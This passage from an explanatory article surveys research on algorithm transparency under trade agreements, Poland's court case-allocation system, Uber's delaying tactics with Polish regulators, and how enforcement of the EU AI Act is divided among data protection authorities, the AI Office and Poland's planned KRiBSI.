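| CPTPP, signed by eleven Pacific countries in 2018 | Source code of mass-market software | Software for critical infrastructure; governments may also require changes to code so that it complies with the law |
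| United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement | Source code and the algorithms expressed in it | Regulators and courts, for a specific investigation or case, with safeguards against leaks |
| EU–UK Trade and Cooperation Agreement | Source code | Courts, administrative tribunals and competition authorities; regulators protecting the safety of users online |
| RCEP, among fifteen Asia-Pacific countries | No source code clause | None needed |

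The exceptions for regulators and courts mostly help once there is a case to investigate. According to Irion, they do not cover a general law that requires independent audits or lets academics and journalists inspect a system. Irion also thinks the clauses protect the interfaces through which a program receives data and returns results. This matters because auditors can often use an interface to test for discrimination without reading any code, by changing one detail about an applicant and comparing the answers.

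A government could still defend such a law under a trade agreement's general exceptions, but it would have to prove that an exception applies. Basu cites a count by the campaign group Public Citizen, which found that 38 of 40 attempts to use the general exceptions in World Trade Organization disputes failed. Those cases were about other subjects, so they are only a rough guide to how a source code dispute would end.

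The argument for the clauses is that governments can abuse access to source code. A state might make a foreign company reveal its code before selling there, then pass the code to a local competitor. The United States has accused China of forcing technology transfers through administrative procedures. ERIA's *Shaping source code provision in DEFA*, a policy brief from an economic research institute for South-East and East Asia, says the clauses are meant to protect foreign firms from such demands, particularly where domestic suppliers do not face them.

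The argument is weaker for agreements between countries that do not force such transfers. Irion notes that nobody accuses the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom or the United States of the practice, yet they include the clause in agreements with each other, partly to set a standard for later negotiations. A narrower ban on passing code to competitors would address the abuse without restricting audits. The Blavatnik School of Government's *AI governance and the future of digital trade policy* (2024) recommends a broad exception for regulation, modelled on the one the EU uses for personal data. It also recommends allowing disclosure to workers, consumers and their representatives outside court cases and official investigations.

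The clauses probably matter less for the public algorithms in Mazur's doctorate than for private ones, such as a foreign lender's scoring software. They do not protect code that the Polish state owns. The EU–UK agreement also permits voluntary disclosure, including in public procurement, so an office buying software can require access to the code in the contract. Irion also reads "source code" as excluding an algorithm's conceptual form, before anyone writes it in a programming language. The papers that exposed the job centres' quota described the algorithm in that form.

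In *Between commodification and data protection*, Słok-Wódkowska and Mazur (2023) also studied clauses on moving data across borders, covering 34 agreements in force before 2 January 2023. They found candidate agreements in two databases, partly with automated text searches, then read and coded the relevant provisions. Some agreements merely say that data flows are important, while others restrict states' power to limit them. Those that free up data flows protect privacy mainly by writing standards into the agreement, referring to international standards or relying on each country's own law. So two agreements with almost the same promise of free data flows can leave governments with quite different powers to protect people's data.

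### Rule-of-law safeguards for an automated state

Mazur returned to SLPS, the system that assigns cases to Polish judges, with Maciej Bernatt, a competition lawyer at the University of Warsaw. Mazur and Bernatt (2024) use it as a case study in *Can the Automated State Be Trusted?* to ask which procedural safeguards make public-sector automation trustworthy. They call for transparency and accountability, but argue that neither can be judged apart from the wider legal system. They also ask who gains power from a system and whether the safeguards make it more democratic and equal.

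The history of SLPS shows why a right of access alone is not enough. Campaigners first asked for the algorithm in 2017, while the ministry was still testing the system. A Warsaw court rejected their claim in 2018, and the Supreme Administrative Court reversed that judgment only in 2021. According to the Moje Państwo Foundation's *Algorithm of the System of Random Allocation of Cases finally disclosed!* (2021), the foundation spent four years in litigation. SLPS had been assigning cases since January 2018, and the media had reported that it repeatedly gave the same judge politically sensitive trials of the same person. Outsiders could not check whether these repeats had happened by chance.

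In *Random Case Allocation System Algorithm as Public Information*, Mazur quotes an earlier report by Poland's Supreme Audit Office, which found that missing functions had kept the project from allocating cases randomly and evenly by the end of the audit. Mazur also points out that the 2021 judgment did not decide how the ministry should release the algorithm or whether the source code was also public information.

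Mazur and Bernatt believe the lessons of SLPS apply well beyond Poland. The need for working courts and auditors surely applies elsewhere, but SLPS is an extreme case. From 2016, the Polish justice minister, whose ministry ran the lottery for judges, also headed the prosecution service as prosecutor general. The same software would be less worrying if an independent court administration ran it, even if its code were just as secret.

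## Research on who should enforce EU digital law

Mazur's current project, "New legal acts, old enforcement problems?", is about the authorities that apply EU law to digital technology. Between 2022 and 2024 the EU adopted five large digital laws that are enforced in different ways. Older laws on competition and personal data still apply to the same companies.

| Law | Subject | Main enforcers |
|---|---|---|
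| Competition law | Cartels and abuse of market power | European Commission and national competition authorities |
| GDPR | Personal data | National DPAs |
| Digital Markets Act | The largest "gatekeeper" platforms | European Commission |
| Digital Services Act | Illegal content and other risks online | European Commission for the largest platforms, national coordinators for most others |
| Data Act and Data Governance Act | Access to data and data sharing | National authorities |
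| AI Act | AI systems and models | National market surveillance authorities and the AI Office |

According to the National Science Centre's project summary, *Nowe akty prawne, stare problemy ze stosowaniem prawa*, the team will compare these areas both as "law in books" (the legislation that sets up the authorities and their procedures) and as "law in action" (the decisions those authorities take).

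The project also examines how the choice of enforcer affects the aims of a law. Some of the newer acts are meant both to improve the EU's internal market and to protect fundamental rights, and an authority used to checking product safety may weigh those aims differently from a DPA. The project also covers how much authorities rely on outside experts. The team will have far more decisions to read in competition and data protection law than under the AI Act, where enforcement has barely begun.

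### How Uber gained time in Poland

Mazur was already studying enforcement in her work on Uber. In *Stalling the State* (published online in 2022 and in a journal issue in 2023), Mazur and Serafin argue that Uber slowed the state down, with help from some politicians. This adds to the common explanation that digital platforms grow because they move too fast for the state. They studied Uber's dealings with Polish authorities from 2014 to 2020 using court judgments, parliamentary debates, press reports, observations of drivers' trials in Cracow, and interviews with a city official, the drivers' lawyer and taxi drivers.

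Uber benefited at first from disagreement over what kind of business it was. Its Polish company registered as an advertising intermediary and a few weeks later as a business consultancy. The infrastructure ministry and the city of Cracow considered it a passenger transport service. But in April 2016 Poland's competition authority, UOKiK, praised Uber's effect on competition and saw no need for the state to intervene.

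Cracow officials began ordering rides through Uber's app and fining drivers who had no taxi licence. Uber deactivated the officials' accounts and restricted their payment cards, so the city had to order new ones. Uber also filed public information requests for the names and card numbers of the officials who had taken the rides. The company was using access to information to obstruct an inspection, while Mazur's doctorate treated such access as a way for the public to check on the state.

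Uber advised drivers to refuse the fines, which forced the city to go to court, and paid for the drivers' lawyers. One of these lawyers asked the court to check with Uber Poland whether the driver had received the fare. The court adjourned to wait for an answer, and Uber Poland replied that it was just an advertising company. The motion delayed the case by several weeks.

New legislation took even longer. In September 2017 the infrastructure ministry proposed rules that would have covered Uber and allowed the authorities to block its app. Two deputy prime ministers, Mateusz Morawiecki and Jarosław Gowin, opposed them, and the American ambassador later wrote to the minister to object to another draft. Parliament passed a weaker version in April 2019. It still required drivers to have a licence but removed the cities' power to make them sit an exam. Uber and other organisations got the transition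 period extended from 30 to 90 days, and a pandemic law then postponed the deadline for registering as an intermediary. Uber complied in September 2020. Its reported number of Polish users grew from 350,000 in late 2016 to 4.5 million in 2021, which made the company much harder for politicians to ban.

The evidence that Uber caused delay is strong, particularly for the trials. It is harder to say how much of Uber's growth came from the delay, because cheap fares and a convenient app would have attracted passengers anyway. Mazur and Serafin call stalling a contributing condition that was not sufficient alone. Some of the delay was also a way of pursuing government policy. As justice minister in 2012, Gowin tried to deregulate taxis but failed after drivers protested. Five years later, he could get much the same result by holding up a new law.

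### Whose expertise the Commission cites

Authorities also need to understand the technology they regulate. In *Who (and why) gets cited by the Commission* (2023), Mazur studied the references to expert knowledge in the European Commission's antitrust decisions against Google. The accompanying dataset, *References to expert knowledge in Google Android, Google Search (Shopping)* (2022), sorts the references by type of source and covers the decisions on Android, Google's shopping service and its advertising business, AdSense.

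Mazur found that the Commission used expert sources to recount the history of a technology or market, explain how it works, justify authoritative claims about it and illustrate points. The justifications deserve the closest look. The claim that people rarely change the search engine already on their phone may decide whether Google broke the law, whereas a mistake about a product's release year probably won't. A court should also know who paid for the research, although a study paid for by a competitor may be sound.

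In 2025 Mazur and Antoni Napieralski published an article on "ecosystems" in competition law. Napieralski works at UOKiK as well as the University of Warsaw, and he and Mazur took part in a panel on enforcement in digital markets, according to ASCOLA's *Competition Law Enforcement in Digital Markets in Poland and Germany*. An ecosystem is a group of connected products, such as a phone's operating system, app store and browser. Competition authorities usually start by defining a single market, so they can struggle with a company whose power comes from the connections between its products. The Android case was partly about such connections, because Google required phone makers that wanted its app store to install its search app and browser too.

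### How the AI Act divides enforcement

In *Embedding digital economy*, Mazur and Renata Włoch criticise the draft AI Act. They argue that the EU presents itself as the only political actor able to protect citizens from new technology while balancing the interests of digital markets and member states. They say the draft appealed to fundamental rights but did not support the "genuine emancipation of citizens". In the subtitle, they call this a "fictitious triple movement". The philosopher Nancy Fraser had used "triple movement" for the struggle between markets, social protection and emancipation.

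The criticism fits the Commission's original draft, which gave people no right to complain to an authority about an AI system. The final act added that right and a right to an explanation of some decisions that rely on high-risk systems. But it is still mostly a product safety law, and most of its duties fall on the companies that make or use AI.

The AI Act bans some AI systems and puts detailed requirements on "high-risk" ones, including those used in recruitment, education, access to essential services and policing. It has lighter rules for systems that pose only transparency risks, and separate rules for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). A GPAI model is the underlying technology, while a system is something people use, such as a chatbot or a recruitment tool built on the model.

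National market surveillance authorities, the kind of body that already checks whether toys and machines are safe, enforce most of the rules on AI systems. The AI Office alone is responsible for the rules on GPAI models, according to interface, a Berlin policy institute. The Office also takes over enforcement when a company builds a system on its own model, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains, though it still needs national authorities for some measures, such as coercive action on a member state's territory.

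Under the AI Act, member states must appoint either a data protection authority or another authority that satisfies the same conditions for some sensitive high-risk uses, including border control and justice. For other uses, they can choose which authority to appoint. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, described these rules in a speech to members of the European Parliament, *Governance and Enforcement structure of the AI Act* (2026).

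| Example | Who enforces the AI Act | What a DPA can do |
|---|---|---|
| A company releases a GPAI model | AI Office | Enforce the GDPR |
| The same company builds a chatbot on it | AI Office | Enforce the GDPR |
| Another company uses the model in a recruitment tool | Market surveillance authority | Enforce the GDPR and request information; also enforce the AI Act if the state appoints it |
| A border agency uses a high-risk system | DPA or an authority that meets the same conditions | Enforce the GDPR or the parallel law on policing; often the AI Act too |
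| An EU institution uses an AI system | European Data Protection Supervisor | The same office enforces data protection law |

### The case for data protection authorities

In 2025 Mazur, Claudio Novelli and Zuzanna Choińska studied whether data protection authorities (DPAs) should enforce the EU's AI Act. Mazur writes in *What should be the role of DPAs* that they examined the legal rules on DPAs' involvement and collected evidence of how active DPAs had been on AI, which they used to propose solutions. Most DPAs had already enforced data protection rules in cases involving automated decision-making, and Mazur considers them well suited to overseeing high-risk AI systems.

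The GDPR and the AI Act overlap substantially. A program that ranks job applicants, for example, processes personal data, may make decisions covered by Article 22 of the GDPR, and will often be a high-risk system under the AI Act. If a data protection authority already investigates such programs, a second authority would have to learn the same skills and might ask the company for the same documents.

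Experience of ADM cases is a fairly weak qualification, though, because an authority can gain it from a few simple complaints and may still have nobody who can test a machine-learning model. Some high-risk systems also involve little personal data. Overseeing a program that helps control a water supply, for example, is closer to an engineer's work than a privacy lawyer's.

Data protection bodies have made the same case for themselves. In 2024, heise online reported that Germany's data protection authorities wanted to lead enforcement of the AI Act (*Germany's data protection authorities also want to enforce the AI Act*). Wiewiórowski says many early commentators saw the choice of his office to supervise AI in the EU institutions as a hint that member states should choose their own data protection authorities. These bodies have an interest in gaining powers and staff, but many governments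 seem to agree with them. *Who Oversees AI in the EU*, which covers national plans up to July 2025, found that data protection authorities received responsibilities, mainly as market surveillance authorities, although some states left them out.

The main argument against DPAs is their record under the GDPR. Zhou (2025), in *From Data Processing to Artificial Intelligence*, a student paper from Stanford, gives the example of Meta. Just before the GDPR took effect in 2018, Meta changed its terms to treat personalised advertising as part of its contract with users instead of asking for their consent. The Irish DPA, the lead regulator for Meta because the company's European base is in Ireland, was ready to accept this. Other DPAs objected, and the European Data Protection Board, where all the DPAs sit, overruled the Irish DPA. Meta was fined €390 million in January 2023, more than four years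 after changing its terms.

Arnal makes a related complaint from the companies' side in *AI at risk in the EU*, arguing that DPAs interpret the GDPR in contradictory ways and that this leads companies to halt projects. The British regulator quickly settled whether Meta could train a generative AI model on its users' public posts, while in the EU the Board took months to issue an opinion that national authorities then had to interpret.

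These are good reasons to doubt national enforcement, but they don't show that another national body would do better. Telecoms regulators or new AI agencies could disagree with those in other countries just as easily, and Zhou expects the AI Act to repeat the GDPR's problems for this reason. If uneven enforcement is the main worry, the remedy is to give more cases to the AI Office.

A more specific worry is that DPAs have done little about generative AI. The Cross-Border Data Forum contrasts the amount of guidance on training generative models with a "near-total absence of formal enforcement", with the Italian authority's ban on the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek as the main exception. This is compatible with Mazur's finding because hers concerns ADM. DPAs have dealt with credit scores and similar systems for years, but a chatbot trained on much of the web raises different questions.

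### General-purpose AI and the missing link

Mazur took up those questions in a July 2026 article, *The role of data protection authorities in the enforcement regime*. It examines how far the AI Act, by involving these authorities, helps with the data protection problems that general-purpose AI creates. Developers may have had no legal basis for using the personal data in their training material, or may use it for a purpose unrelated to the one it was collected for. It is also hard to tell people what happens to their data or to let them exercise their rights over it.

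Data protection authorities (DPAs) keep all their powers under the GDPR, so they can still investigate a model's developer. Whether they also enforce the AI Act's rules on AI systems depends largely on their government. Enforcement for general-purpose AI relies mainly on the AI Office, and market surveillance authorities have a limited role. Mazur finds no provision that directly ensures that DPAs and the AI Office tell each other when they open a case.

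If a company trains a model on web pages that include people's medical details, a DPA might investigate whether this was lawful while the AI Office checks the summary of training data that the AI Act requires the company to publish. The AI Office could accept the summary even if the DPA finds that the company should never have used the data. Both could be right because they apply different rules, but the company could receive instructions that are hard to reconcile. Each authority might also spend months gathering evidence the other already has.

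Mazur proposes a procedure requiring DPAs and the AI Office to notify each other about GPAI cases. She thinks it would be most useful where the DPA is not a market surveillance authority. Without such a procedure, cooperation may depend on how the CJEU interprets the principle of sincere cooperation, a treaty duty on the EU and its member states to assist each other.

The CJEU applied that principle to a similar problem in a 2023 case about Meta. It held that a competition authority may consider whether a company has broken the GDPR, but must consult the DPA if the DPA is investigating the same conduct or has ruled on it. This duty helps when an authority knows it is dealing with a data protection question, but it helps less when the AI Office is applying only the AI Act and has no reason to ask. Notification would solve this with little effort, though it would not settle whose view prevails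 if the AI Office and the DPA disagree.

Mazur uses the involvement of data protection authorities (DPAs) as a proxy for how well the AI Act can deal with data protection problems. That is reasonable for a study of legal texts, but the proxy works only if DPAs act once they are involved. If they mostly publish guidance, notifying them of more cases may not change much.

Authorities can also coordinate less formally. Wiewiórowski says the Board and the Commission are preparing joint guidelines on how the AI Act and the GDPR fit together. These should reduce disagreements about the law, but an authority won't learn from them that another has opened a case. Even having one body do both jobs doesn't entirely solve the problem. Wiewiórowski's office has put its AI Act staff in a separate unit from its data protection staff and is considering new rules on how the two should cooperate without breaching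 confidentiality.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which the Commission proposed in November 2025, would amend the AI Act to postpone the main duties for high-risk systems and give the AI Office more of the enforcement, including for AI systems that form part of very large online platforms. Mazur's missing link would then matter in more cases. The EU's data protection bodies supported simpler cooperation between authorities, but MLex's *EU data watchdogs back AI Act simplification but warn against weakening safeguards* reports their concern that some changes could undermine accountability and fundamental rights. By mid-March 2026, the member states had agreed their negotiating position and European Parliament committees had endorsed the amendments, with a full Parliament vote due on 26 March.

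### Poland's separate authority

Poland's government has chosen a different model from the one Mazur's research favours. It plans to make a new body, the Commission for the Development and Safety of Artificial Intelligence (KRiBSI), the country's only market surveillance authority for AI. In *The AI Act's enforcement gap*, Króliński (2026) found that only Lithuania had also picked a single authority, and it used an existing one. France planned to involve 14 bodies. *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act*, a survey by the Irish research centre ADAPT, found that 67% of the jurisdictions it covered spread the work across existing regulators.

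The Polish government argues that AI specialists are scarce, and that if every regulator needed its own, public bodies would compete for them. KRiBSI would include representatives of the competition, financial, broadcasting and telecoms regulators to bring in knowledge of particular industries. Companies could ask it for a binding opinion on how the AI Act applies to their product, which would help a small firm unsure whether its software is high-risk.

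The government left the DPA off that list after the DPA had asked to be a permanent observer, a status meant to protect its independence, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *Questions surround Polish AI governance model after privacy watchdog is left out*. The draft then left unclear how the two bodies would avoid parallel investigations. By July 2025, the DPA was calling an advisory role without a vote inadequate and asking for a real part in decisions, according to *Unfinished Architecture*, a commentary on the draft. DataGuidance reports that the DPA had also objected to being left off Poland's list of authorities that protect fundamental rights under the AI Act, which can demand documents about high-risk systems.

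The staffing argument is serious, and it would also support giving the whole job to the DPA, which already has investigators and legal independence. The government's choice makes more sense for systems that involve little personal data than for programs that score unemployed people or assign court cases, where the DPA has more relevant experience.

KRiBSI's independence is also in doubt. Earlier drafts gave it a separate office with its own legal personality, but the finance ministry objected to the cost. In the February 2026 draft, the unit doing the daily work would be part of the Ministry of Digital Affairs, so the ministry would control its staff and budget. This could be a legal problem as well as a political one, because an authority that takes the DPA's place in areas such as policing and justice has to meet the same conditions of independence, which under EU law include having its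 own staff. As of March 2026, the bill had not reached parliament, where its design could still change.
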